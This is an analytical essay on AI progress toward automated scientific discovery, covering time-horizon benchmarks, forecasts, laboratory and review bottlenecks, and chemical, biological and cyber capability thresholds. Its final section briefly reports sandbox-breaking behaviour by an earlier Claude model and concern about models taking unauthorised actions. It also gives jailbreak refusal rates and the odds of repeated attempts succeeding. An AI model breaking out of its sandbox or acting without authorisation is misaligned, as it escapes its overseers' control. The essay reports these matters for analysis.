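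Some scenarios of fast progress also failed to occur. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for expecting 8-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

### Known answers and clear scoring

FrontierMath's problems have known answers, and METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score. Research problems seldom have these features. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin also argues that METR's tasks involve no other agents, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes, and that its sample of human workers is small and biased. METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

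METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though the length of the tasks AI systems can complete differs greatly between fields. But Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reward training. The mathematical proofs described earlier are therefore weak evidence that discoveries will come equally fast in subjects where programs cannot check the answers.

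### Half the time or four times out of five

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether a system is reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The curve behind these figures would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, though METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure this accurately.

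Reliability matters most when errors build up unnoticed. A five-stage project succeeds 3% of the time if each stage works 50% of the time, compared with 33% if each stage works 80% of the time. But if a test catches every failure, the agent can try again, and even a tiny success rate can be useful, as the Erdős results showed.

AI companies have begun to publish figures for their own work, where tasks are messier than in benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's own experts might finish it up to ten times as fast.

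OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough fit of METR's curve to these figures, treating each range as a single length in the middle, gives the following horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
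|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At a 50% success rate the horizon doubles about every five months, while at 80% it barely grows. The exact numbers are unreliable because each curve is based on only two points and the 80% values lie outside the range of the data. Employees may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. Still, the difference between the two growth rates helps explain how optimists and sceptics can disagree about the same company.

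### Whether choosing a question is just a longer task

A long task, in METR's sense, has parts that depend on one another, as when each repair to a program reveals a new fault. Solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each have solved one. Much research is made up of parts that depend on one another. But Bisht and colleagues argue that choosing a problem is different in kind from solving one, since it requires judgement about what a field needs and what its laboratories can do. In battery research, for example, an AI system can search for a material that conducts ions well, but scientists still have to decide whether conductivity is what limits batteries or whether ease of manufacture matters more.

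METR's November tests give this objection some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's researchers likewise think they are better than AI at choosing directions. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came mostly from people. But some who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, and one credited it with important suggestions. Another doubted that people would keep their advantage for long.

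If judgement turns out to be a separate skill, that would limit AI systems' autonomy more than their ability to make discoveries, since OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof after staff had chosen the problem.

### The plateau objection

Agents may also run out of ideas during long projects. *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), from the investor's publication Air Street Press, summarises a talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind. In her account, agents working on open problems improve early and then stall, while human experts keep improving. She thinks developers know how to search for anything they can measure but cannot yet measure what makes an idea promising. For example, an inventor in the 1800s would not have arrived at a computer by improving the abacus, because early computers needed the vacuum tube, which came from work on radio signals.

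The article gives no data for the plateau. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest from the previous section, comes closer to providing some. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR looked for each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. The six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gain was noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster.

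Agents fell behind as budgets grew, but the newer ones got further before they did. The contest has an exact score, so the lack of a measure of success cannot fully explain the stall. OpenAI's agents kept making progress on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, with thousands of them trying different approaches. How soon a system stalls seems to depend on the problem and on how its developers organise the search.

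### Barriers that fell before

Supporters of the scaling argument can reply that AI has passed many barriers that critics have named, and that judgement could be the next. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Karnofsky (2025) points out that recognising objects, transcribing speech and resolving simple ambiguities all once separated people from machines. He argues that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits.

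The past growth of AI capabilities is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that AI won't make discoveries. It is weaker evidence that AI soon will, because researchers could score nearly all the earlier tasks, and so could tell whether a change to a model had helped. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, and reward training works poorly with such slow feedback.

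### Whether the trend will continue

METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. It has seen no slowdown since, but an S-curve could look the same at this stage.

Some forecasters look instead at the inputs to AI development. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product of these is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". The growth in spending cannot last, since ten years of it would turn $10 billion into about $95 trillion. Without it, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 4.5 a year. However, if each equal gain in ability needs ten times as much compute as the last, even tenfold annual growth would raise ability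 by only the same amount each year.

Falling costs could bring more discoveries even if AI systems became no more capable. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed AI workload to fall by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, a search like OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes, which cost roughly $6.5 million, would cost about $6,300 in five years. Many more people could then try such searches on their own problems. Limits on experiments would still slow work that needs a laboratory.

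### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts began to predict much faster progress in November 2026, after METR reported on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, but considered that share very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check these estimates.

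Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Even the fastest version of their previous model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. Their new methods mostly give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but several of them depend on the METR report or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks some people have overreacted.

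Naam gives no date for automated research. The last row of the table extends his 16-minute figure for OpenAI from October 2026, using the two doubling times from earlier:

| Source | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
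| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% chance in 2027 |
| Extension of Naam's figure | 80% success on real company tasks that take a person a working year | Early 2031 or 2034 |

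These forecasts are partly about different things. A company might replace its engineers with AI while people still choose the research questions, and AI could make discoveries in mathematics long before it took over either job.

OpenAI's next figures could help show which side is right. If the 80% horizon on its internal work doubles every four months, it will rise from 16 minutes to about two hours by October 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 52 minutes, and at the rate in the rough fit above, about 25 minutes. A two-hour horizon would be strong evidence against Naam's view, while a 25-minute horizon would be strong evidence against the prediction that AI will replace researchers in 2027.

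To assess judgement, METR could repeat its test with designs from both people and models, without telling its staff who wrote each one. If the staff found the models' designs as useful as the human ones, it would be hard to argue that such systems can't choose good questions. If horizons on benchmarks reached several months and the staff still found none of the models' designs useful, Bisht and colleagues would have a much stronger case.

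## The physical and institutional limits that remain

Forecasts that AI will replace researchers mostly concern work done at a computer. Much of science also needs living cells, scarce instruments, patients and official approval, and a better model does not by itself speed up the work that depends on them. This creates a validation bottleneck, the delay that arises when people and machines produce ideas faster than anyone can test or review them. Google DeepMind expects the bottleneck to worsen, because many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities.

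Results can accumulate quickly when a computer does all the testing. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a public table of 126 record networks. Each is the largest known network in which no point has more than a certain number of links and any two points are within a certain number of steps of each other. A program can check a new record exactly. Contributors replaced 192 records across 80 of the entries between January and 7 October 2026. AI systems that search for such networks arrived at about the same time, but DeBardeleben warns that the log of earlier years is incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the burst.

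### How one slow step limits a project

Suppose nobody can shorten a fraction s of a project's time, and everything else becomes k times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

The steps that can't be sped up limit how much faster a whole project can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a project takes 100 days and 30 of them are spent waiting for cells to grow, making the other work ten times as fast cuts the total to 37 days, a 2.7-fold speedup. Even if the other work took no time, the project would still take 30 days, a 3.3-fold speedup.

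*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses this law to interpret a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. If 10% of scientific work is insight that must happen in sequence, and AI makes the rest almost instant, science becomes about ten times as fast, and a century of work takes about ten years. That is the slow end of Amodei's range, but the 10% is an assumption, so the match is not evidence for the forecast.

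The 30 days of waiting in the example can also shrink. Suppose they consist of ten three-day experiments run one after another, because only one idea in ten works. If the researchers get better at choosing ideas, so that one in two works, they need two experiments on average instead of ten. The waiting falls to six days, and the maximum speed-up rises from 3.3 to about 17. If they run all ten experiments at once, however, choosing better saves money but not time.

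AI research systems have low success rates. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that it took about ten machine-learning ideas to get one that worked. It cites another system, DeepScientist, which produced about 5,000 ideas and 21 real innovations, or one in roughly 240. At that rate, three-day experiments run one after another would take about two years to produce one success.

It is less clear that AI can choose which experiments to run. In a test DeBardeleben describes, ranking hypotheses by a model's confidence worked better than asking a model to judge them, but was still far from reliable. Strict selection can also exclude experiments that would have produced surprising results. In the chemistry project described earlier, GPT-5.4 predicted that the additive TEMPO would fail, so a laboratory that ran only the most promising experiments might never have tried it. DeBardeleben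 recommends that facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of the programme.

### Growth, instruments and materials

To study the nerve disease ALS, researchers turn patients' cells into motor neurons. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), a Google scientist says this takes about three months, and that ageing the neurons takes another eight to twelve weeks. A robot could tend the cells at night but could not make them grow much faster.

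Running tests in parallel helps more. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest dose of a drug that protects these neurons, to within 1/1,024 of the possible range. Halving the range with each test, as in the antibiotic example, would take ten rounds, or four to five years. Testing 31 doses at once divides the range into 32 parts, so two rounds narrow it by a factor of 32² = 1,024. That takes less than a year but uses 62 cultures instead of ten.

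Telescopes and particle accelerators are hard to duplicate, so researchers have to queue for them. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the length of an average job, where ρ is the fraction of time the instrument is busy. When it is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four job lengths. At 95%, the wait is 19 job lengths, although demand has risen by less than a fifth. A modest increase in AI-generated proposals could therefore cause long delays at a busy facility.

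Automation can greatly increase capacity for routine work. Maria's robots can run 12,000 reactions a week, compared with about 15 for a chemist who does three each working day. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where specimens and procedures are standard, and much less where a field depends on unique observations or very large facilities. For example, robots cannot go back and measure a supernova that everyone missed.

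Simulation is most useful when materials are slow to make. During a three-month attempt to make a new material, a computer could run about 700 three-hour quantum-mechanical calculations in a row. It could rule out many poor candidates if earlier measurements had shown where its predictions are reliable. Neither simulation nor parallel work can replace a unique specimen, though automated equipment may run more tests on it by using smaller samples.

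### Noise and unwritten skill

Noisy measurements need repeating. As a rule of thumb, an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups needs about 16(σ/δ)² samples in each, where σ is the spread among samples that should be identical. With a spread of 40% and a real improvement of 10%, that is 256 samples per group. Halving the spread reduces this to 64. Robots can help by handling samples more consistently and running repeats in parallel. But repeats do not remove an error that affects every sample in the same way, such as one from a badly calibrated instrument.

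Experienced scientists also know things they rarely write down. Bisht and colleagues mention reagents that vary between suppliers, published procedures that work only after some adjustment, and results that look too clean. Automation does not remove the need for such knowledge. In Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, staff had to adjust the solutions by hand to get more consistent results from identical samples.

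Laboratories can record some of this knowledge. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a program trained on unpublished failed experiments chose better conditions for making certain new crystals than experienced chemists did. Google DeepMind describes "skills", often simple text files in which scientists tell an agent how to do a task. But some people cannot explain how they recognise a suspicious result, so they cannot write instructions for it. Agents may also make the shortage worse in the long run, because junior scientists learn much of their judgement from the routine work that agents would take over.

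### Chips and power

Agents need computers and electricity, and they need more of both as automation, simulation and parallel work increase. By mid-August 2026, according to DeBardeleben, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. If each busy agent needed one kilowatt for its chips and cooling, a million agents would need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

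Cheaper computing eases this limit faster than most of the others. If the cost of a fixed AI workload falls by three quarters a year, as Genewein and colleagues expect, a budget that pays for 1,000 agents today would pay for 4,000 next year. Google DeepMind nevertheless expects laboratories to spend more on agents in total, because they will assign longer and more complex tasks.

### A drug that AI helped to design

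Rentosertib is a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports the results of an earlier trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

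The next trial of rentosertib should enrol 320 patients and give each the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). Doctors gave the first dose in September 2026. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, says in a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026) that under favourable conditions, approval will take three to four years from the start of this trial.

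The steps take time for different reasons:

| Step | What the time is for | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients at 47 centres | Waiting | More centres, or software that finds suitable patients |
| Treating each patient for 52 weeks | Learning whether the drug works and is safe over a year | Very little, without giving up some of that knowledge |
| Analysing the results | Learning | Software |
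| Review by the regulator | Permission, and an independent check of the evidence | More reviewers and clearer data |

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could speed up recruitment by searching medical records for suitable patients. Even if recruitment, analysis and review took no time, the 52 weeks would remain. Three to four years would become one, which is close to the 3.3-times speed-up in the earlier example. Choosing better drug candidates could save more, since a company whose drugs were twice as likely to succeed would need half as many trials for each approval.

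Researchers often need permission before they can collect new data. Insilico has also developed an inhaled version of rentosertib, and *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators cleared it for a first trial with about 80 people. The active ingredient is the same, but nobody knew how people would tolerate inhaling it, and the company could not find out without permission to test it on them.

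### Safety, data, liability and money

Smaller steps in research may also need permission. A facility may require a safety review before anyone runs an instrument, and the owners of genetic, medical or virus data often restrict who can use them. Google DeepMind thinks an agent with secure access to the data could do in days an analysis that now takes years of doctoral work. It suggests building on OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers work with health data securely.

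DeBardeleben argues that an institution can give an agent control of an experiment but cannot transfer responsibility for the outcome to it. If the experiment injures someone, a person or organisation must bear the liability. Laboratories therefore have a reason to keep people approving risky steps, even if an agent would usually make the right decision.

Experiments also need funding, and AI has made it harder to decide whose to fund. Scientists now use AI to write more grant applications, and funders can no longer infer much about the quality of an idea from good writing. Britain's Medical Research Council has gone back to interviewing shortlisted applicants. Google DeepMind notes that such measures can raise costs, and that relying more on track records may favour established scientists.

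### Journals and preprint servers

Scientists in physics, mathematics and computer science usually post their papers on a server called arXiv before peer review. It used to receive about 24,000 papers a month, according to Physics Today. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that it received a record 42,152 in October 2026. That is about 1,900 papers per working day, and volunteers moderate them.

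The server has introduced several restrictions:

- Since 2025, its computer science section has accepted review and position papers only after peer review, as The Decoder explains.
- Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026).
- In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they have plainly not checked. CERN Courier (2026) gives invented references as an example of the evidence it requires. After the ban, ETV Bharat (2026) adds, the authors can post only papers that have passed peer review.
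- By October it had capped new submissions at two per author each month. It told Gault (2026) that submissions had doubled in two years.

The cap may stop a few people from posting dozens of papers, but about 21,000 authors posting two each would match October's total. The other rules pass some of the checking to endorsers and journals, which have the same problem. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* describes a study by the journal *Organization Science* that found submissions had risen dramatically and quality had fallen since ChatGPT appeared. The article also objects that the ban applies to every author of a paper, including those who trusted one of a hundred colleagues to check the references.

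Google DeepMind suggests letting referees use agents too, starting with tasks such as finding errors. Many journals forbid this, although some referees do it secretly. Agents could considerably shorten the queue of papers awaiting review, but if referees and authors used similar models, both might miss the same mistakes.

### How mathematicians are responding

Formal proof checking should ease this problem in mathematics, but it removes only part of the work. More than half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have no formal proof. Refereeing all 722 at one a week would take one mathematician about 14 years, whereas the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 of the papers within days, in addition to the three it withdrew.

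A correct proof is of limited use if nobody can follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have thrown it away. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, was more positive. He found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

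Several groups have proposed rules for disclosing AI use or new places to check AI-generated work. According to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and warns that reviewers are under increasing pressure. Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. Trombetti's *ProofForum* (2026) presents a website where mathematicians can openly discuss, correct and eventually validate AI-generated proofs.

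AGMAI, an independent advisory group, went further after more than 600 mathematicians replied to its survey. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to formalise proofs where possible and to publish the prompts, the estimated costs and the number of comparable problems their models failed to solve. It also asks them to pay for the work of understanding the results, with existing non-profit institutions distributing the money. This funding would address the bottleneck more directly than disclosure does, because a company that published more proofs would have to pay for more people to study them. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice, but critics say the company disregarded much of it, including a request to stop trying advanced problems on models that outside scientists cannot use.

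More than 1,000 mathematicians have joined an association that limits their use of AI. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* describes its two main levels. "Vegetarians" refuse to work with AI companies or to write papers with chatbots, while "vegans" keep AI out of their research altogether. These limits may preserve human skill, but they do not reduce the number of papers that need checking.

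### Whether the limits will keep discovery gradual

DeBardeleben supposes that AI becomes better than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer. Capable agents would then make it easier to choose experiments and judge results. But reasoning alone would not provide measurements that nobody had made, or the authority to act on them. On this view, progress in much of science would depend on how fast laboratories, hospitals and regulators could work.

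Others expect the limits to loosen. King argues that AI scientists could make research faster, cheaper and more reproducible, with thousands of them working on one problem. He thinks the field is ahead of schedule to automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes a potential hundredfold acceleration if laboratories no longer have to wait for researchers to analyse data and plan the next experiment.

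By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold acceleration is possible only if at most 1% of the original time cannot be shortened. For a four-year project, that is about two weeks. This might be realistic for adjusting the structure of a molecule, one of the paper's examples, but not for a trial that treats each patient for a year.

Governments are paying to expand laboratory capacity. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories, and the US government's Genesis Mission will connect national laboratories with universities and AI companies. Britain already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. This spending should shorten queues for instruments, but it won't make neurons grow faster. Automating one step also tends to expose a bottleneck in the next, as Molecule.one's chief executive says in IT之家.

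The disagreement is partly about whether to measure how long each project takes or how many projects run at once. With ten times as many laboratories, scientists could grow ten times as many batches of neurons, even though each batch would still take months. The gradual view is therefore more convincing for a single drug than for science as a whole. Even a speed-up of 3.3 times would fit 33 years of progress into ten.

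### Which limits protect people

Some of these limits protect people and others are only queues. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether anyone would be at greater risk if the wait disappeared but the check stayed the same:

| Limit | What it protects | What is only a queue |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Patients, from useless or harmful drugs | Slow recruitment |
| Safety review | Staff, neighbours and trial participants | Waiting for a committee to meet |
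| Restricted data | Patients' privacy, and the public if the data could help someone do harm | Paperwork for harmless data |
| Peer review | Readers and later researchers, from errors | Months spent looking for a referee |
| Funding decisions | Public money | Long gaps between application rounds |
| Liability | People whom an experiment might injure | Disputes over who has to sign |
| Instrument capacity | Nobody | All of it |

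Hiring more regulators could shorten the wait for rentosertib without making its evaluation less thorough. Cutting the trial's treatment period from 52 weeks to 12 would save more time, but the trial would then miss any side effect that first appears after six months.

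## New knowledge that could cause catastrophe

Some of the limits on useful research also slow people who want to do harm. An attacker can ignore ethics committees and drug regulators, but cannot make cells grow faster. How much AI could help an attacker depends partly on whether it can go beyond its training data. If models can only repeat what people already know, they can spread dangerous knowledge but not add to it. Governments could then list the known dangers, restrict access to them and prepare defences. A model that makes discoveries might produce a danger that governments have not anticipated.

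Even a model that could only repeat what is known might do great damage by giving many people an ability that only a few specialists have now. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy. The proofs and chemical results described earlier show that models can go beyond known facts. The distinction between known and new knowledge is also unclear, as with Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil.

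### How two companies draw the line

Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model reaches one. Anthropic's main thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's levels for cyberattacks are High and Critical:

| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Latest judgement |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use known weapons | Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached it |
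| CB-2 | Replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon | Not reached as of November 2026 |
| High | Remove bottlenecks that now limit cyberattacks | OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal | GPT-6 Astra reached it in September 2026 |

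In both schemes, the upper threshold requires something new, but CB-1 and CB-2 also differ in who gets the help. According to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, CB-1 covers people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and CB-2 covers teams that already have experts. A skilled team seeking help with a known weapon doesn't fit either definition neatly.

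Anthropic has also reworded its CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier version described assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that halved a skilled team's work might meet the earlier version and fall far short of the new one.

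A model that does not reach CB-2 may still be useful to experts. In June 2026, after the change, Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### How Anthropic reached its latest finding

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Zvi quotes the company's evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In each of two research scenarios, 16 experts had up to 16 hours to produce reports using the model, and graders then scored the reports.

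Most of the experts (13 in one scenario and 14 in the other) said they could not have finished in time without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, whereas the experts took two, assuming eight-hour days. The estimate for reproducing reports written with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at literature review and computational analysis, but that it cited papers only loosely related to the problem and exaggerated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. These weaknesses are serious if the model has to replace a leading specialist, but matter less if a specialist is using it and can reject its bad ideas.

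Zvi agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed its mind. Without a figure set in advance, the company could judge each new model to be only slightly better than the last and never decide that one had reached CB-2.

MCNAIR, the group that reviewed the evidence for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, also pointed out that this evidence depended on exercises that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the group knew of dated from May. Exercises with experts are slow and expensive to repeat, while Anthropic now releases models every couple of months.

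Anthropic made the CB-2 finding itself. Publishing the full evidence could help an attacker, so outsiders cannot check the finding as easily as they could check the Riemann proof by running its Lean code.

Anthropic has treated leading models as having CB-1 abilities since at least June. Its summary page says it also does this for Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model. The decision is partly a precaution and does not require proof that the model has helped anyone build a weapon. It means stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks. Organisations doing legitimate research can apply for access to Mythos.

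### Why OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI first said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

Some of OpenAI's evidence came from a benchmark of known security flaws, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Part of that score could be explained by Astra having seen the flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

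While taking the second test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found more unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. These discoveries show that Astra can go beyond public knowledge much more convincingly than the benchmark scores do. Somebody might have known of the flaws and kept them secret, just as researchers in Copenhagen already knew of the enzyme system that Claude found, but Astra could not have copied a secret that was never in its training data.

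All this evidence comes from OpenAI. The published examples cover few systems, while the definition of Critical refers to many. OpenAI may have more evidence that it cannot safely release. Its claim about the two flaws will become easier to check because it is reporting them to the software's maintainers.

Anthropic, by contrast, says that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the upper tier of its own cyber scale. According to Zvi, a model in that tier must be able to run whole operations autonomously, develop new means of attack and adapt to keep its access. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, without running a whole operation. The two assessments therefore don't show that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.2.

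OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached Critical, but limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors conversations and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. It is concerned about the model taking unauthorised actions itself, as well as people misusing it.

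### Why software flaws are easier to discover

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its designers meant to prevent. An AI system that suspects a flaw can run the program to check whether it is real, so it can rule out wrong guesses with little effort, as AlphaEvolve does when it searches for algorithms.

Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a real flaw on each independent attempt. In 5,000 attempts, it would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and testing each attempt would show which had worked. If each attempt needed a week of laboratory work, a team making one attempt at a time would wait about 19 years, on average, for its first success.

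A test copy of a program can also be identical to the copy that people use, so a flaw found in the test copy will exist in the other too. Simulations of living things are only approximations, and somebody has to check them against measurements. But real computer networks differ from a test machine, and their defenders may notice an attack, so finding a flaw is only part of a successful attack.

Anthropic tests how well its own models find already published flaws. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 such flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. As with Astra's perfect score, these results don't show how many of the flaws they found were new to the models.

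Some evidence about new flaws comes from defenders. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says that each generation of Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, Mozilla's discovery figures for Mythos 5.2 were roughly double those for Mythos 5.1. This is more persuasive than a benchmark because Mozilla knows its own bugs directly, but it works closely with Anthropic and has not said how it calculated the figures. Anthropic also says that an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

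The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model before release, as did METR and a group called Frontier Design. Outsiders therefore had some role in judging its risks, but the rediscovery figures come from Anthropic.

Grinstead's account also shows that finding flaws can make software safer, because once Mozilla knows about a flaw, it can send every user a fix. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly people install the fix. There is no comparably quick way to correct a biological weakness in millions of people.

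### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

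The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks stood in for a biological procedure that could have harmful uses, and the main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

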